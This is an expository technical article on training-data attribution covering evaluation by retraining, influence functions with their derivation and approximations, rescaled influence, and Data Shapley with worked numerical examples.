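# Training-data attribution: influence functions, Data Shapley and the problem of adaptive optimisers

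## What an attribution score estimates and how it is checked

Training-data attribution estimates how much individual training examples contributed to a machine-learning model's parameters or outputs. Suppose a language model completes the sentence "Marie Curie was born in" with "Warsaw". Its training set may hold dozens of articles that give her birthplace, thousands that mention Warsaw, and millions that have nothing to do with either but taught the model English. An attribution method estimates how much each article contributed to the answer. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) lists the uses of such estimates: explaining predictions, debugging models, finding mislabelled or poisoned examples, choosing training data and putting a value on it.

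A training example "caused" an output, in the counterfactual sense used here, if a model trained without it would have produced something different. Retraining a large model once for every example is infeasible, so an attribution method gives each example a numerical score that estimates how retraining without it would change the output.

A few terms recur in every method. A model's parameters, written $\theta$, are the numbers that training adjusts. The loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ measures how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ does on an example $z$. For a language model, it is usually the negative log of the probability the model gives to the correct next token (a word or piece of a word), averaged over the text. The gradient $\nabla\ell(z;\theta)$ is the vector of the loss's derivatives, one for each parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The Hessian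 $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. It describes curvature, which is how the gradient changes as the parameters change. The query $q$ is the test example or model output, such as the sentence about Curie, whose causes in the training data we want to find.

### Two update rules

Training proceeds in small steps. At step $t$ the training program takes a minibatch $B_t$, a handful of examples (8 in some of the experiments below, 512 in others), and averages their gradients:

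$$g_t=\frac{1}{|B_t|}\sum_{z\in B_t}\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t).$$

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) then moves the parameters a short way downhill:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta_t\,g_t ,$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate. In that step each example in the minibatch shifts the parameters by $-\eta_t/|B_t|$ times its own gradient, whatever the other examples contain. Much of the mathematics of attribution rests on this simple proportionality.

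Momentum and weight decay are two common additions. Momentum replaces $g_t$ with a running total, $m_t=\beta m_{t-1}+g_t$, where $\beta$ is a little below one, so each gradient keeps affecting the updates for several steps after its minibatch is used. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, which discourages large values.

Most large models train with a different rule. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced an optimiser that gives each parameter its own step size, and Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, changed its treatment of weight decay to make AdamW. In the form that Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) use in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, with steps counted from zero, AdamW computes

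$$m_t=(1-\beta_1)\,g_t+\beta_1 m_{t-1},\qquad v_t=(1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2+\beta_2 v_{t-1},$$

$$\hat m_t=\frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^{\,t+1}},\qquad \hat v_t=\frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^{\,t+1}},$$

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta_t\Big(\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\varepsilon}+\lambda\,\theta_t\Big).$$

All operations apply to each coordinate separately. The first moment $m_t$ is a running average of past gradients and acts as momentum. The second moment $v_t$ is a running average of their squares. Dividing the first moment by the square root of the second (preconditioning) gives a parameter with usually large gradients a smaller step per unit of gradient, and if every gradient doubles, the step stays the same. The constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Kingma and Ba suggest $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.999$. With those values, a gradient's weight halves in about seven steps in the first moment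 and about 690 in the second.

The hats mark bias correction. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small early on. After one step with the suggested settings, $m$ is a tenth of the gradient and $v$ is a thousandth of its square, so the ratio $m/\sqrt v$ would have size 3.2 without the correction and has size 1 with it. Kingma and Ba derive the divisor for $v$ from the running average's expected value, which after $k$ steps equals the true second moment times $1-\beta_2^k$ if the gradients' distribution is steady.

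The term $\lambda\,\theta_t$ is the weight decay, which shrinks every parameter by a fraction $\eta_t\lambda$ at each step. L2 regularisation, an older method, instead adds a multiple of $\theta$ to the gradient. Loshchilov and Hutter proved that the two methods take identical steps under plain SGD once $\lambda$ is rescaled by the learning rate, but not under Adam. Adam's division also applies to the added term, so parameters with large past gradients decay less than the rest. AdamW keeps the decay out of the division. Loshchilov and Hutter scale the decay by the learning-rate schedule but not by the base learning rate, whereas the form above, which *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (2025) also uses, multiplies it by the whole learning rate. Values of $\lambda$ are therefore not directly comparable between papers that use different forms.

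For attribution, the important difference between SGD and AdamW is that an example's gradient enters AdamW's step twice. It contributes to the numerator and also to the denominator, where the gradient of the whole minibatch is squared. The parameter change the example causes is therefore no longer proportional to its own gradient, and the example continues to affect later steps through the moving averages in the numerator and denominator.

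### Three targets

Write $S$ for the training set and $\theta(S)$ for the parameters that training on it produces. The leave-one-out effect of example $z_i$ on query $q$ is

$$\Delta_i(q)=\ell\big(q;\theta(S\setminus z_i)\big)-\ell\big(q;\theta(S)\big),$$

the loss after removal minus the loss before. From here on, a positive score means that the example helped: without it the model does worse on the query. Where the measured output is one for which higher is better, such as a probability, the score is the output with the example minus the output without it, so the sign keeps its meaning. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, and Deng and colleagues follow the same convention, but the literature is not uniform. Giving an example slightly more weight and removing it have opposite effects, and Park and colleagues, for instance, describe the influence function as the effect of extra weight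 while printing the formula with the sign that fits removal.

The definition hides a difficulty. Two runs on the same data end in different parameters, because the initial values and the order of the examples are random. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, distinguish two questions that follow from this. One concerns a new model, on average over runs; the variation between runs is then an error that no attribution method can remove. The other concerns one specific model, with every random choice held fixed, and there the data alone determine the answer. (A narrower variant leaves the example out of a single recorded training step and replays the rest.)

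The second target is the effect of removing a group $G$ and retraining, $\ell(q;\theta(S\setminus G))-\ell(q;\theta(S))$. The third is an example's share of the model's total performance. This share is usually defined as the Data Shapley value, an average of the example's marginal contributions over subsets of the other examples.

Leave-one-out effects, group effects and Shapley values can all differ. Suppose two documents state the same fact, and the query loss is 3 if the model has seen neither and 1 if it has seen either or both. Removing one document changes nothing, so each has a leave-one-out effect of 0. Removing both raises the loss by 2, which is the group effect. The Shapley value divides that 2 equally, giving each document 1. All three results are correct, but someone deleting an author's entire output needs the group effect, while someone dividing a payment among authors needs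 the Shapley values.

Park and colleagues observe that the great majority of methods nonetheless define a group's importance as the sum of its members' scores, some as an axiom and others, like influence functions, because a first-order approximation implies it. For the two documents, adding up the leave-one-out effects gives 0, but their true combined effect is 2.

### Checks against retraining

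The most direct check is to retrain the model without one example, measure the effect, repeat this for other examples, and correlate the effects with the scores. The correlation used is either Pearson's or Spearman's. Pearson's is the covariance of the two lists divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it measures how nearly the points lie on a straight line. Spearman's is Pearson's computed on ranks, so it measures only whether the two lists have the same order. In practice the two are close. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, compared them for the subset test described below, in 220 combinations of data, method and number of runs, and found gaps of at most about 0.02. Neither correlation is sensitive to scale, so scores that are a hundred times too large can still reach a correlation of 1.

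Li and colleagues ran the leave-one-out check on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. They picked 50 training examples at random before computing any scores, then retrained the model without each one under 50 random seeds, for a total of 2,500 runs plus controls. For each of 487 queries, they ranked the 50 examples by measured effect and by score. The mean Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.40 for LoRIF, their own influence-function method with compressed gradients, and 0.36 for LoGRA, an earlier one. Noise that remains after averaging over seeds must explain some of the gap from 1, though how much is unclear. Removing a single example seldom changes a model more than random variation between runs does. *RL-IF* (2026), on reinforcement learning, reports an extremely low signal-to-noise ratio for single examples, so it also removes groups of 4,096 records.

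Groups are also the basis of the linear datamodeling score, now the standard measure. It grew out of a finding by Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*: a linear function of which examples a random training subset contains can predict a network's output almost perfectly, once one averages that output over 100 models trained on the same subset. Park and colleagues turned this into a test:

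1. Draw $m$ random subsets of the training set, each holding a fraction $\alpha$ of it.
2. Train a model on each subset, or several models with different seeds, and record the output on the query.
3. Predict each output by adding up the scores of the examples in the subset.
4. Take the Spearman correlation between predictions and outputs, then average over queries.

Under the sign convention above, the sum of the scores should rise as the query loss falls, so it is compared with the negative of the loss or with another output for which higher is better.

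Step 2 saves computation because each retrained model can be used for all the queries. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) used 100 subsets, several seeds for each, and up to 2,000 queries.

Seed noise limits the score that even a perfect method can reach, and this limit is rarely reported in published tables. Vary and colleagues show that the measured Pearson correlation equals the true one divided by $\sqrt{1+\lambda_{\text{noise}}/R}$, where $\lambda_{\text{noise}}$ is the variance due to the seed divided by the variance due to the choice of subset, and $R$ is the number of seeds averaged per subset. They estimated $\lambda_{\text{noise}}$ on three common tasks. The last two columns use their formula to give the highest score a perfect method could reach on a query with the median $\lambda_{\text{noise}}$.

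| Task and model | Noise-to-signal ratio (Vary and colleagues) | Ceiling, 1 seed | Ceiling, 5 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images, ResNet-9 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| QNLI question answering, BERT | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| WikiText-2 text, GPT-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

A result of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 may thus be much better than 0.5 on QNLI. Using few subsets adds a smaller bias, typically also towards zero. Vary and colleagues correct for both biases, and on CIFAR-10 their correction for the number of subsets made 32 subsets as informative as 96 without it. Ilyas and Engstrom also found that their method's score falls as they remove more of the data, because a linear estimate is most accurate near the full training set. Figures obtained with 1% and with 50% removed are therefore not comparable.

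A high score shows that sums of attribution scores put random subsets in roughly the right order. It does not show the size of any effect, or that the top-ranked example is the right one, because each sum combines thousands of small contributions. It can also miss interactions between examples entirely. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives a case with six subsets, four of utility one and two of utility zero, that additive scores do not order correctly. This pattern can arise when a task needs one example from each of two interchangeable pairs. All four examples deserve the same score by symmetry, so every subset of two has the same predicted total, but four of the six subsets succeed and two fail.

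Removing the examples that a method ranks highest is closer to what a user would do. Li and colleagues did this for ten queries, using GPT-2 small and a training set of 232,585 blocks of text. Deleting the 128 blocks that LoRIF ranked highest raised perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) on the query by 0.87, and deleting the top quarter raised it by 13.1. Deleting the bottom quarter lowered it by 4.2, which suggests that the sign of the scores is informative. The larger deletions also shortened training, so their results reflect both the missing examples and the smaller number of training steps.

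### Retrieval of relevant examples

The third check needs no retraining for each subset. The experimenter starts with queries whose supporting documents are known and counts how many of those documents a method ranks near the top. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter language model on documents about made-up functions, each of which always returns the same value. Because the functions were invented, nothing in the model's earlier training could supply the answers. The paper's measure, Recall@N, is the fraction of a fact's $N$ supporting documents that appear among the $N$ highest-ranked documents.

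With one document per fact, TRAK, the gradient-based method of Park and colleagues, reached a recall of about 0.9. With fifty, its recall fell below 0.1, and that of EK-FAC, an influence-function method, fell from 0.70 to 0.45. BM25, a search formula that only matches words, did well throughout because the invented function names are distinctive. Yu and colleagues attribute much of the failure to the methods' averaging over a document's tokens, which dilutes the contribution of the few that carry the fact. Recall can also be low when a method estimates the leave-one-out effect accurately. If fifty documents teach the same fact, removing any one of them may change almost nothing, and an accurate estimate would then rank it low. Poor recall is therefore weak evidence that a method estimates the effect of removal badly.

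Good recall on a retrieval benchmark is weak evidence that a method finds influential documents, because a relevant document need not be influential. Li and colleagues tested this distinction on OLMo-3-7B, an open language model. They had another model grade the top retrieved example for relevance from 1 to 5, and separately measured how much one extra training step on the retrieved examples raised the probability of the query's answer. Ranking by similarity of internal representations scored higher than LoGRA on relevance (2.83 against 2.49) but lower on the effect of the training step (0.144 against 0.546). Results also vary between retrieval benchmarks. Yu and colleagues note that BM25 does better than gradient-based methods on some and worse on others, and that the reason is unclear because the benchmarks differ in corpus, queries and task. In addition to their own retrieval test, they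 ran a causal test on FTRACE-TREX, an existing fact-tracing benchmark, in which they deleted the top-ranked documents, retrained the model and measured how much factual accuracy it lost.

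## Influence functions, from robust statistics to neural networks, 1974 to 2017

An influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect from gradients and curvature at the trained parameters, without retraining. The idea comes from robust statistics, which studies how far a few odd observations can shift an estimate. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treated an estimator as a function $T$ of the data's distribution $F$ and studied its first derivative. Suppose we mix into $F$ a small fraction $\epsilon$ of observations that all equal $x$. The influence curve is the rate at which the estimate moves:

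$$\mathrm{IC}(x)=\lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{T\big((1-\epsilon)F+\epsilon\,\delta_x\big)-T(F)}{\epsilon},$$

where $\delta_x$ is the distribution with all its mass at $x$. For the mean, this works out as $x$ minus the mean, so a single extreme value can shift the estimate by any amount. For a trimmed mean, which discards a fixed share of the largest and smallest values, the curve levels off. Hampel also discussed M-estimators, which minimise a sum of losses over the data. Training a model by minimising its average loss is M-estimation, so the same derivative is available in machine learning wherever the loss is smooth enough.

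Statisticians working on linear regression studied deletion directly. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, proposed a measure of each data point's contribution to the least-squares coefficients $\hat\beta$, which statisticians now call Cook's distance. Linear regression allows an exact answer. If $X$ is the matrix of all inputs, $x_i$ the inputs of point $i$ and $e_i$ its residual (the observed value minus the fitted one), then deleting the point changes the coefficients by

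$$\hat\beta_{-i}-\hat\beta=-\frac{(X^\top X)^{-1}x_i\,e_i}{1-h_i},\qquad h_i=x_i^\top (X^\top X)^{-1}x_i .$$

The number $h_i$ is the point's leverage. If the point's observed value rose by 1, the fitted value there would rise by $h_i$. Cook's distance is $\frac{r_i^2}{p}\cdot\frac{h_i}{1-h_i}$, where $p$ is the number of coefficients and $r_i$ is the residual divided by its estimated standard deviation. It is large for points that fit badly and have unusual inputs. Cook and Weisberg (1980) warned in *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression* that a fitted model may reflect the peculiarities of a few cases more than the overall relationships between the variables. The data sets were tiny by present standards. Koh and Liang (2017), who brought the method to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*,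 mention one from the 1980 work with 24 data points and 10 parameters.

Hampel's curve requires a functional of the true distribution behind the data, and Cook (1986) thought it "may be more of a hindrance than a help" for diagnostics based on reweighting cases. The derivation used in machine learning avoids the true distribution and changes the weight of one observed example.

### Deriving the formula

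Let $R(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_i \ell(z_i;\theta)$ be the average training loss, $\hat\theta$ its minimiser and $H=\nabla^2R(\hat\theta)$ the Hessian there. Give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$ and minimise again:

$$\hat\theta_\epsilon=\arg\min_\theta\; R(\theta)+\epsilon\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

At the new minimum the gradient is zero:

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\,\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta_\epsilon)=0 .$$

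This holds for every small $\epsilon$, so the derivative of the left-hand side with respect to $\epsilon$ is zero too. The weight $\epsilon$ enters both as an explicit factor and through $\hat\theta_\epsilon$, which gives

$$\big[\nabla^2R(\hat\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\,\nabla^2\ell(z;\hat\theta_\epsilon)\big]\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}+\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta_\epsilon)=0 .$$

Setting $\epsilon=0$ turns the bracket into $H$, and solving for the derivative gives

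$$\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0}=-H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta).$$

Koh and Liang credit this result to the 1982 book by Cook and Weisberg, *Residuals and Influence in Regression*. Each example has weight $1/n$ in $R$, so removing $z$ means setting $\epsilon=-1/n$. If the derivative stays roughly constant over that distance, the parameters change by

$$\hat\theta_{-z}-\hat\theta\approx\frac1n H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta),$$

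and by the chain rule the loss on a query $q$ changes by

$$\Delta_z(q)\approx\frac1n\,\nabla\ell(q;\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta).$$

A positive value means $z$ helped. If $H$ were the identity matrix, the score would be the dot product of two gradients, and $z$ would help whenever a gradient step that lowers its own loss also lowers the query's. The inverse Hessian enlarges the gradient in directions of low curvature, where moving the parameters raises the loss on the other training examples only slightly.

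Koh and Liang used logistic regression on images of handwritten 1s and 7s to show why the inverse Hessian matters. Labels $y$ are $+1$ or $-1$, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and the score becomes

$$\frac1n\; y_q\,y\;\sigma(-y_q\hat\theta^\top x_q)\;\sigma(-y\,\hat\theta^\top x)\;x_q^\top H^{-1}x .$$

The two $\sigma$ terms are the probabilities that the model assigns to the wrong label, so a training image that the model fits badly has more influence. Pixel values are never negative, so without $H^{-1}$ every training image of a 7 would appear to help with a test image of a 7. Including $H^{-1}$ shows that many 7s are harmful, because they are very different from the test image by the model's measure of similarity.

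The formula rests on several assumptions. Training must have reached a minimum, where the gradient is zero, and retraining must reach the new minimum nearby. The loss must be twice differentiable and the Hessian invertible. Koh and Liang initially assume strict convexity, which also makes the minimum unique. The change in weight must be small enough that its effect is approximately linear, which is more plausible for one example in 50,000 than for a fifth of the data. The formula doesn't include the optimiser, so SGD and Adam would produce identical scores if they ended at the same minimum.

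### The mean of four numbers

Suppose the training data are 1, 2, 3 and 10, the model is a single number $\theta$, and the loss is $\frac12(\theta-x)^2$. The minimiser is the mean, 4. The second derivative of each example's loss is 1, so $H=1$. The gradient for the value 10 is $4-10=-6$, and the formula predicts that removing it changes $\theta$ by $\frac14\times(-6)=-1.5$, to 2.5. The actual new minimiser is 2, the mean of the remaining numbers.

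The loss is exactly quadratic here, so the error comes from the curvature used. Summed over the data, the curvature is 4 before the removal and 3 after it. The influence function divides the gradient by 4, which still includes the removed point's curvature. Dividing by 3 gives the correct change of $-2$.

A second error can arise when the parameter change is converted into a change in the query's loss. A query with the value 2 has a loss of 2 at $\theta=4$ and 0 at $\theta=2$, so the true effect of the removal is $-2$. The query's gradient at $\theta=4$ is 2, so the chain rule gives $2\times(-1.5)=-3$. Using the exact parameter change of $-2$ gives $-4$, which is less accurate, because the chain rule treats the query's curved loss as a straight line. A better estimate of the parameters therefore does not guarantee a better estimate of the loss.

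### Rescaled influence functions

Dividing by the remaining curvature is a Newton step: it approximates the remaining loss by a quadratic and jumps to that quadratic's minimum. At $\hat\theta$ the gradients of all the examples sum to zero, so the remaining gradients sum to minus the removed ones. For a removed set $G$ the step is

$$\hat\theta_{-G}-\hat\theta\approx\Big(\sum_{i\notin G}\nabla^2\ell(z_i;\hat\theta)\Big)^{-1}\sum_{i\in G}\nabla\ell(z_i;\hat\theta).$$

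This is exact for linear models with squared loss, whatever the size of $G$. But each new set needs its own matrix inverse, and the estimates for single examples no longer add up to the estimate for a group. Lyu, Jang and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Influence Functions for Better Model Change Estimates*, accept these drawbacks because they want to edit a model after specific deletions, not rank examples.

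Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, found a cheaper compromise. They compute the Newton step for each example alone and add the results to estimate the effect of removing a group. In logistic regression and other generalised linear models, this only requires multiplying each example's ordinary influence by $1/(1-h_i)$. For logistic regression,

$$h_i=\hat y_i(1-\hat y_i)\,x_i^\top H_{\Sigma}^{-1}x_i ,$$

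where $\hat y_i$ is the predicted probability and $H_\Sigma$ is the Hessian of the summed loss. This is the leverage correction from linear regression. In the four-number example $h=\frac14$, and the factor of $\frac43$ turns $-1.5$ into $-2$.

The size of the correction depends mainly on the number of parameters per example. Without regularisation, the leverages sum to the number of parameters, so with 100 parameters and 10,000 examples the average leverage is 0.01 and the correction is negligible. With 5,000 parameters and the same number of examples, the average leverage is 0.5, and a typical influence estimate is too small by a factor of about two.

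Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the method on logistic regressions that classified images, emails and sounds from fixed features. One task, distinguishing dogs from fish, had 2,048 features and only 1,800 examples. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data, at random or in clusters and other structured groups, refitted the model, and compared predicted with actual changes in test predictions, test loss and training loss. Ordinary influence functions typically underestimated the changes. The rescaled estimates were close to the true values in nearly every case, but were visibly off on the sound data and on the smallest samples of a film-review data set. Strong regularisation made the two methods agree, because it adds curvature that remains when examples are removed.

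These results help explain the earlier finding that influence functions often underestimate the effects of removing groups of training examples but rank the groups well. If all examples have similar leverage, the missing factor is nearly constant and leaves correlations unchanged. When leverages differ, the ranking can also fail. On a cat-and-dog task, ordinary influence functions misranked the removed groups, while the rescaled version remained accurate.

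Adding single-example corrections still ignores interactions between examples. Removing both 3 and 10 from the four numbers lowers the true mean by 2.5, to 1.5. Ordinary influence predicts a fall of 1.25, the rescaled version 1.67 and the group Newton step 2.5. The rescaled estimate does badly here because all four examples act on the same single parameter. In high dimensions, different examples tend to act in nearly perpendicular directions, and Rubinstein and Hopkins prove a bound on the gap between their estimate and the group Newton step that shrinks as these directions overlap less. For linear regression on random Gaussian inputs, with $n$ examples and $d$ parameters, their informal analysis suggests that the gap is relatively small while the number of removed examples is well below $n/\sqrt d$. An earlier guarantee for ordinary influence functions covers only about $n/d^2$ removals.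 With 10,000 examples and 100 parameters, those limits are 1,000 and 1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

All of their experiments used logistic regression, so they don't show how much the correction helps in a neural network. The correction also still needs the inverse Hessian.

### Avoiding the inverse Hessian

For a model with $p$ parameters the Hessian has $p^2$ entries, which is a trillion for a network of only one million parameters. Computing and inverting it takes on the order of $np^2+p^3$ operations. Koh and Liang never form the matrix. They first compute

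$$s_q=H^{-1}\nabla\ell(q;\hat\theta)$$

for the query, and then take its dot product with each training gradient. One difficult calculation per query therefore serves the whole training set.

The calculation relies on Hessian-vector products. The product $Hv$ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction $v$. Automatic differentiation can compute it by holding $v$ fixed and taking the gradient of the scalar $\nabla R(\theta)^\top v$. For a single example, this takes about as long as computing an ordinary gradient.

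Koh and Liang used two ways of getting from products with $H$ to a product with $H^{-1}$. The first treats the inversion as a minimisation problem:

$$H^{-1}v=\arg\min_t\;\tfrac12\,t^\top Ht-v^\top t .$$

The gradient of this expression is $Ht-v$, which is zero exactly when $t=H^{-1}v$. The conjugate gradient method solves the problem with one Hessian-vector product per iteration. An exact solution takes up to $p$ iterations, but far fewer usually give a good approximation. Each iteration goes through all the training data.

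The second way, a stochastic method from Agarwal and colleagues (2016) that the literature calls LiSSA, samples the data instead. It starts from the matrix version of the geometric series,

$$H^{-1}=\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}(I-H)^i ,$$

and builds up the sum recursively. At each step it replaces $H$ with the Hessian of one randomly drawn training example $z_{s_j}$:

$$u_0=v,\qquad u_j=v+\big(I-\nabla^2\ell(z_{s_j};\hat\theta)\big)u_{j-1}.$$

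Because the draws are independent, the expected value of $u_j$ equals the series cut off after $j$ steps. Averaging several runs reduces the noise.

The series converges only if every eigenvalue of $H$ (the curvature of the loss along one of its principal directions) lies between 0 and 2. Scaling down the loss brings large eigenvalues into this range. Small eigenvalues slow convergence. Reducing the error to 1% takes about 460 terms along a direction with curvature 0.01, and about 4,600 with curvature 0.001. Negative eigenvalues, which are common in neural networks that have not reached a minimum, make the series diverge.

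The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue. This stabilises the answer but also changes it. With $\lambda=0.01$, the estimated shift along a direction with curvature 0.01 is half of what the undamped formula gives, while the shift along a direction with curvature 1 hardly changes. Lyu and colleagues avoid this bias by iterating with $H^\top H$, whose eigenvalues are the squares of those of $H$ and so cannot be negative. They report that their solution satisfies the original equation with an error 9.6 times smaller than that of the best competing solver. However, a more accurate inverse does not always give a better attribution, because where the curvature is negative, the undamped formula moves the parameters towards a maximum along that direction, which retraining would not do.

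### Koh and Liang's retraining tests

Koh and Liang first tested the formula where its assumptions hold. They trained a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters on 55,000 images of handwritten digits and picked a test image that the model misclassified. They then removed the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence, one at a time, retraining the model and measuring the change in test loss after each removal. The predicted and actual changes matched closely. The stochastic series, with 10 runs of 5,000 steps each, also gave accurate predictions. A single run was noisier but still identified the most influential images.

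They then tested a loss that is not differentiable everywhere, using a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose hinge loss, $\max(0,1-s)$, has a kink. The second derivative is zero away from the kink, however near an example is to it, and the formula therefore greatly overestimated influence. They solved this by replacing the hinge with a smooth curve only when calculating influence. For the 100 most influential examples, the Pearson correlation between predicted and true changes was 0.95 with a very close approximation to the hinge and 0.91 with a much looser one.

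The hardest test was a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, trained with Adam on a tenth of the digit images. After 500,000 iterations it had not converged, and its Hessian had negative eigenvalues, so Koh and Liang used a damping of 0.01. For the 100 most influential images, the correlation was 0.86.

Their explanation for the success without convergence is that a Newton step from an unfinished model has two parts. If $g$ is the remaining gradient of the training loss, the step is approximately

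$$-H^{-1}g-\epsilon\,H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z;\theta).$$

The first part is progress that training would have made anyway, and it is the same for every example. The second part depends on $z$ and is the ordinary influence estimate.

The correlation of 0.86 is encouraging, but the test was a favourable one. Koh and Liang retrained from the trained parameters for 30,000 steps, which keeps the new solution close to the old one, whereas training from scratch could produce a very different one. They checked only the examples with the highest scores, whose effects are the easiest to tell apart from noise, and their network was very small. Later studies of larger networks often found much weaker agreement.

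### Debugging and attacking models

Influence functions can help people find wrong labels. Koh and Liang flipped the labels of a random 10% of 4,147 training emails in a spam-filtering task and simulated a person checking emails one at a time. They ranked the emails by self-influence, the estimated rise in an example's own loss if it is removed from the training set. Over 40 repetitions, repairing the data set took fewer checks in this order than in random order or in order of highest training loss.

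Another experiment used a model that predicts whether diabetic patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Of the 24 children under ten in the training data, 3 had returned. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the 21 who had not, leaving four children, three of whom had returned. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. Its coefficients did not reveal the cause, since 14 of its 127 features had larger coefficients than the one marking a patient as a child. Influence scores pointed to the four remaining children. For a randomly chosen child that the model got wrong, these four were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The three who had returned pushed the prediction the wrong way, and the fourth pushed it the right way.

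An attacker can use the same mathematics against a model. Differentiating the influence formula with respect to a training image's pixels shows which small changes to the image would most increase the loss on a chosen test image. Koh and Liang applied this to a classifier of dogs and fish, retraining only the top layer of a large image network on 1,800 images. Their changes were so small that they disappeared when the pixels were rounded to the usual 8 bits. The unmodified classifier got 591 of 600 test images right. Altering one training image, chosen separately for each target, flipped the prediction on 335 of the 591, or 57%. Altering two images flipped 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one. The changes were invisible to the eye but large in the network's internal features, so a defender who examined those features might detect them.

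## Data Shapley and other estimates from retraining on subsets, 2019 to 2023

Influence functions start from one trained model and estimate how removing an example would change it. Another family of methods trains many models on different subsets of the data and compares their performance. This takes far more computation, but it doesn't require a Hessian or a converged model, and it can show what an example contributes when most of the other data are missing.

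The best-known of these methods, Data Shapley, comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide what a group of players earns together. Lloyd Shapley published a solution to this problem in 1953. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, treated the training examples as the players and the trained model's performance as their earnings.

### The formula and its axioms

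Let $U(S)$ be the performance, usually the accuracy on held-out data, of a model trained on a subset $S$ of the training set $N$, which has $n$ examples. The Data Shapley value of example $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\frac1n\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[U(S\cup\{i\})-U(S)\big].$$

The term in brackets is the example's marginal contribution to $S$. The formula averages the marginal contributions over all subsets of the same size, then averages over the sizes, so each size from 0 to $n-1$ counts equally. Equivalently, one can add the examples to the training set one at a time, record how much performance changes when $i$ is added, and average that change over all possible orders.

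Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the whole gain in performance, $U(N)-U(\varnothing)$.
- Symmetry: two examples that make the same contribution to every subset get the same value.
- Null player: an example that never changes performance gets zero.
- Linearity: if a performance measure is a sum of other measures, an example's value is the sum of its values under each.

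Symmetry and the null-player axiom are hard to object to. Linearity is useful because accuracy is an average over test examples, so one can compute values for each test example and average them. Efficiency is the disputed axiom. A market that divides a fixed payment among data owners needs it, but Kwon and Zou (2021), in *Beta Shapley*, consider it inessential for machine learning. Many applications use only the ranking of the examples, and doubling every value breaks efficiency without changing that ranking.

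Ghorbani and Zou listed only the other three axioms and stated incorrectly that these determine the formula up to a constant. Leave-one-out effects also satisfy all three, as does a family of rules that game theorists call semivalues. Without the efficiency axiom, the choice of Shapley's weights needs some other justification.

### Near-duplicates in a three-example game

Suppose that A and B are near-duplicates and C is useless. Accuracy is 50% with no data or with C alone, 70% with A or B alone or with either plus C, and 72% with both A and B, whether or not C is present. Removing A from the full set lowers accuracy from 72% to 70%, so its leave-one-out effect is 2 points. The same holds for B, and C's effect is zero. For the Shapley values we need all six orders:

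| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 20 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 20 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 2 | 20 | 0 |
| Average | 11 | 11 | 0 |

The Shapley values add up to the full gain of 22 points, whereas the leave-one-out effects add up to only 4. As with the two documents that stated the same fact, leave-one-out gives each near-duplicate little credit for what it could supply alone. A's leave-one-out effect of 2 points is still the right number for deciding whether to delete A.

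Dividing credit this way also rewards copying. Those two documents had a value of 1 each. If the owner of one submits a second copy, each of the three documents gets 2/3, so that owner's share rises from 1 to 4/3 although the model is no better. Ghorbani and Zou do not propose paying people exactly their Shapley values.

### Truncated Monte Carlo and Gradient Shapley

A training set of $n$ examples has $2^n$ subsets, so exact calculation by retraining is possible only for tiny data sets. Ghorbani and Zou estimate the values by sampling orders, a method they call truncated Monte Carlo:

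1. Shuffle the training examples.
2. Add them one at a time, retrain the model after each addition, and credit the new example with the change in performance.
3. Once performance is within a set tolerance of what the full data set achieves, stop retraining and credit every remaining example with zero.
4. Repeat with new orders and average the credits until the averages settle.

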